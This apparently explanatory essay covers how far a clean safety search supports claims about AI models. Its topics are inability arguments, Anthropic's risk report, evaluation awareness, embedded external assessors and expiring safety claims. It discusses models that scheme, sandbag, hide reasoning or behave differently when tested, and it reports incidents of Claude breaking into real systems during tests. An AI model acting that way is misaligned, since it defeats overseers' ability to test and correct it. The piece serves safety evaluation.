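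A mixed team of people and machines is a better answer for many failures. Machines can try thousands of variations, while people can suggest kinds of attack that the machine wouldn't have tried. But a second tester adds only the failures that the first one missed. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, the machine found 47 failures and the experts found 12, so the combined total could be anywhere from 47, if the machine also found all 12 of the experts' failures, to 59, if it found none of them. One way to measure what a second tester adds would be to plant faults of a kind that the machine's designers don't know about.

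Mixed teams of people and machines help least with failures that neither can recognise from the model's output. To find these failures, testers need access to the model's internals. A probe of those internals doesn't depend on whether an answer is convincing. Heidari and colleagues' probes detected a distinction between tests and real use that the models rarely mentioned.

But the probes worked well in some layers of a model and no better than guessing in others, and their readings for individual prompts were almost useless for predicting which replies would mention a test. Researchers also need examples of what they want to detect before they can build a probe. Here they used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair mentioning a real user and the other an evaluator. They have no such examples for a failure that nobody has yet recognised.

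## What may a developer claim after a search that found nothing?

A clean result supports only the claim that one search of one version of a system did not find one kind of harm. Developers usually also want to claim that the system is safe enough to release. That requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have asked for safety cases for decades.

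### The inability argument

The simplest safety case holds that the system could not do the harm even if someone asked it to. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model can't break into a well-defended company network. Its testers set up practice networks, tried to get the model to break in, and failed. To get from there to "the model can't do it", the developer needs three premises:

1. The tasks were the right ones. A model that could break into a real company would have broken into at least one of the practice networks.
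2. The testers drew out the model's full ability. They got as much out of it as a capable attacker would.
3. There is a margin for later improvement. Tools and methods that people invent after the test won't close the gap between what the model can do and what the attack requires.

The first premise is false if attackers need less from the model than the test requires. A model that can't complete a break-in alone may still do the hard part for a criminal who handles the rest.

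The second fails when the harness is poor, as the official ARC-AGI-3 one was for GPT-5.6 Sol, or when the model holds back.

The third can fail even if the testers did everything right at the time. Existing models reached about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games after researchers built a more elaborate harness. Partial results help because a model that completes 2 of an attack's 10 steps leaves far more margin than one that completes 9, although both fail the test.

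The argument works only if all three premises are true. If a developer is 90% sure of each premise and the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. If one is false, the model may still be harmless, but the argument no longer supports that conclusion.

Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developer then has to argue that attackers can't get past the safeguards. That argument has much the same premises, except that the developer must have tried the right attacks rather than the right tasks, and must leave a margin for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

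### Anthropic's case that its models are not secretly misaligned

Neither argument covers a model that does harm of its own accord. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses this case at length, mainly for Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger internal model that the company calls Model 2.

The report defines a model's internal computation as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it, for example, unethical or illegal, and if it could plausibly influence what the model does. The misalignment need not be visible in the output, so a model with no recorded failures could still be misaligned under this definition.

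Anthropic then classifies misalignment as known or unknown, and as pervasive or context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, while context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Misalignment is severe if it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models.

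The third of the report's eight main claims is that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It has four grounds:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with adversarially designed training processes suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
- The assessment of these models' alignment makes it unlikely.

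Only the last ground rests directly on a search of these models that found nothing, though the first must partly rest on similar searches of their predecessors. None of the four is strong enough to support the conclusion alone, so it depends on their combined strength. Suppose the odds of misalignment start even and each ground divides them by three. If the grounds are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 81, which leaves a chance of about 1%. If they overlap enough to count as only two independent grounds, the chance is 10%. Misalignment that Anthropic's methods can't detect would cause this kind of overlap, because the methods would have missed it in the earlier models too.

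In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz largely accepts the third claim, because pervasive misalignment would probably have shown up somewhere. But he doubts Anthropic's view that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessment. He argues that it undermines the assessment much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. A scheming model, unlike a harmless one, has a reason to behave differently when it is being tested.

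This makes the report's first claim very important. It is an inability argument that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In tests, they were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. If the models do lack these abilities, one with bad intentions would probably have given itself away. But a model with strong covert abilities might also hide them in these tests. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic itself admits many of the other claims would fail if this one did.

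The claim also needs a safety margin, because this inability may not last. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released weeks after the report, can already solve hard mathematics problems without writing out its working, although it is another company's model.

Anthropic lists four main limitations:

- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
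- Evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

A clean result is weakest on the last of these, context-dependent misalignment. Suppose an audit raises no false alarms and has a 95% chance of finding misalignment that appears everywhere, but a 20% chance of finding misalignment that appears only in rare conditions. A clean result then divides the odds of the first kind by 20 and the odds of the second by only 1.25. Anthropic is accordingly less confident in its claim about context-dependent misalignment, and Mowshowitz finds the evidence for that claim thin. He adds that the misalignment might appear only when the model is confident that nobody is testing it.

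Something similar had already happened in the British hacking exercise, where Mythos 5 behaved worse than Anthropic's audits had suggested. This shows that the audits can miss serious context-dependent behaviour, but it doesn't refute the claim about pervasive misalignment, because the behaviour appeared in a particular setting.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but raised the rating because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. This seems the right way to treat a safety case, because incidents that a developer didn't foresee are evidence against its way of reasoning, even if it can't yet identify the premise that failed.

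### Below which threshold?

The same report says that Anthropic's models fall short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This claim about ability depends on how the developer words the threshold. Anthropic changed its wording from AI that can "significantly help" the relevant attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

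The change is arguably justified, because a threshold that every useful science assistant crosses would give a developer little information. But a reader who sees only "below the threshold" in two successive reports would not know that the threshold had moved. Mowshowitz thinks developers should need much stronger reasons to change their rules, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He also worries that the new wording covers only one way AI could help.

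In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Claude Mythos Preview was such a change, so far ahead of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, that Mowshowitz compares the jump to several ordinary releases. A developer that found a comfortable margin on Opus 4.6 could have lost the whole margin in one release.

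Anthropic also had to make a claim about a different kind of clean result. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The fault also switched off the logging that would have sent suspicious chats to reviewers.

When Anthropic discovered this, it had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people had sent, about 133 million exchanges. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

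Even with thirty clean transcripts, up to about 34 of the 378 could be concerning, at 95% confidence. The larger uncertainty is how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, because staff read only what it had flagged. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it now considered it more likely that other similar problems existed. It also revised February's rating from very low to low.

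### What a clean result should come with

Kaur proposes a 22-field form that a developer would fill in for each model and each kind of harm before citing a clean result in a safety case. Most of the fields fall into six groups, and this table shows example entries for an invented test.

| Group | What the developer reports | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The harm, the imagined attacker and the method of search | Experts try to get step-by-step help for a beginner attacking a company network |
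| Unit of trial | What counts as one independent try | One campaign, started from scratch by a new team |
| Effort | Exact numbers of trials and failures, and how closely the trials are related | 3 unrelated campaigns, no failures |
| Detection rate | How often the search succeeds on a model known to have the fault, and on an acceptable one | 9 of 10 runs on the faulty model, at most 1 in 10 on acceptable ones |
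| Bound | The highest failure rate consistent with the result | Up to a 63% chance that another such campaign succeeds |
| Claim licensed | The strongest statement the numbers support | The odds that the model has the fault are about 12 times smaller |

The last two entries look contradictory because they use different evidence. The bound is very loose because three campaigns are too few to rule out a high success rate. The claim is stronger because it also uses the known case, where the same search usually works. It still assumes a cautious detection rate of 61%, based on 9 finds in 10 runs. Using the observed 90% instead would make the odds 729 times smaller.

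Other fields cover whether the result would carry over to real use. The developer reports how much the test prompts differ from real requests, whether the model behaves the same when testers reword a prompt, and how well it resists kinds of attack the developer kept out of its preparation. Kaur also wants developers to set the standard of evidence beforehand, including how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one.

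For harms too rare for any affordable benchmark to detect, the developer should state in the last field that a clean result can't certify the model, and name the other evidence it relies on.

The form has no field for the testers' hours, skill or pay. Developers tend to publish the hours anyway, and they should keep doing so, because one team's detection rate is weak evidence of another's.

They publish much less of the rest. Anthropic described the procedure for its first bounty in detail and estimated the hours, so a reader could fill in the first row and part of the third. The reader would have to leave blank the detection rate and any claim that depends on it. A reader could fill in even less from the announcement that testers had found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5.

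One of Anthropic's investigations came close to providing a detection rate. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter whether Anthropic could affirm that these were the only ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

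The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This result is encouraging, but it is consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%. The scan's designers also already knew what the four incidents looked like, so it may be worse at finding incidents that look different.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. In 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

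Parts of the code closely match the premises of an inability argument. Testers have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as realistic attackers could, and guard against sandbagging. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, a developer has to leave a safety margin in case the model's abilities improve after the test or the test didn't fully draw them out. Developers generally also have to bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

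The UK AI Security Institute's principles for judging misuse safeguards, also from 2025, are guidance rather than law. They ask a developer to take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, and which attackers they have to stop.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, for example from red-teaming.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
5. Justify the conclusion that the evidence and the plan are enough.

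A developer that defines success only after seeing the results can choose a definition that its model meets. For example, it could choose "no universal jailbreak", which is a much easier standard to meet than "no useful help for an attacker".

### Outsiders on the inside

A developer that searches its own system and reports that it found nothing has a conflict of interest. Outside testers help, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they have often arrived too late, when the model was finished and about to be released. Some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Others depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by sending prompts to a finished model.

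In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations for a similar arrangement: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

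The assessors can't publish everything they learn. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic gave up any veto over the embedded METR team's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is reasonable if the finding is a working jailbreak.

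A veto would be worse than a redaction, because it changes which results the public sees. Suppose assessors review ten systems and find serious problems in four. If the developers block three of those four reports, the public sees seven reports, six of them clean. Clean reports are then much weaker evidence, even though nobody has written anything false.

Two METR reviews of the August report show how the terms of review have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but let it appear without redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive private data. The company could redact non-public information,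 but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

With that access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. So a developer and an outsider can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when they see much the same evidence.

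Apollo obtained a similar right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. This right may matter more than the right to publish any particular finding. When assessors report that they found nothing, readers can judge how much to discount that result only if they know what the assessors were not allowed to examine.

Critics think OpenAI's programme is too small. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, and quotes safety researchers who say the pilot falls far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint but still welcomes the pilot because its partners are credible and no one is forcing OpenAI to run it.

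### Why the claim should expire

A clean result shows that one version of a system withstood the attacks tried at the time. Attackers then get better tools, read one another's jailbreaks and have no deadline. Suppose a developer is 95% sure at release that no one can break its safeguards, and there is a 10% chance each month that someone invents a way to break them. The developer should be only about 50% sure after six months and 27% sure after a year, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. The 10% is invented, but any constant monthly chance would also lower confidence over time.

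Developers already date their claims to some extent. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic said it was describing the state of risk in early summer, based mostly on evidence from up to 20 August. The August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July, a month before publication. Mowshowitz remarks that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

A date alone leaves readers to guess when the claim stopped being true. An expiry rule would say in advance what ends it, for example:

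- a new version of the model, or further training of the old one
- new tools, a better harness or much more computing power for the same model
- a change to the safeguards, or the discovery that they were switched off
- a new kind of attack that works on similar models
- an incident that the safety case had treated as very unlikely
- a fixed period, even if none of these has happened.

Signatories to the EU code must update their safety report on a model when they have reason to think the report's justification no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

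A developer can retest its models without repeating the whole campaign each time. When a new jailbreak appears, the developer can try it on all its current models within hours, along with the attacks that worked on older ones. But this checks only for known attacks, and a new version of a model may fail in new ways. The developer therefore also needs a fresh search from time to time, with different planted faults and people who didn't take part in the last search.
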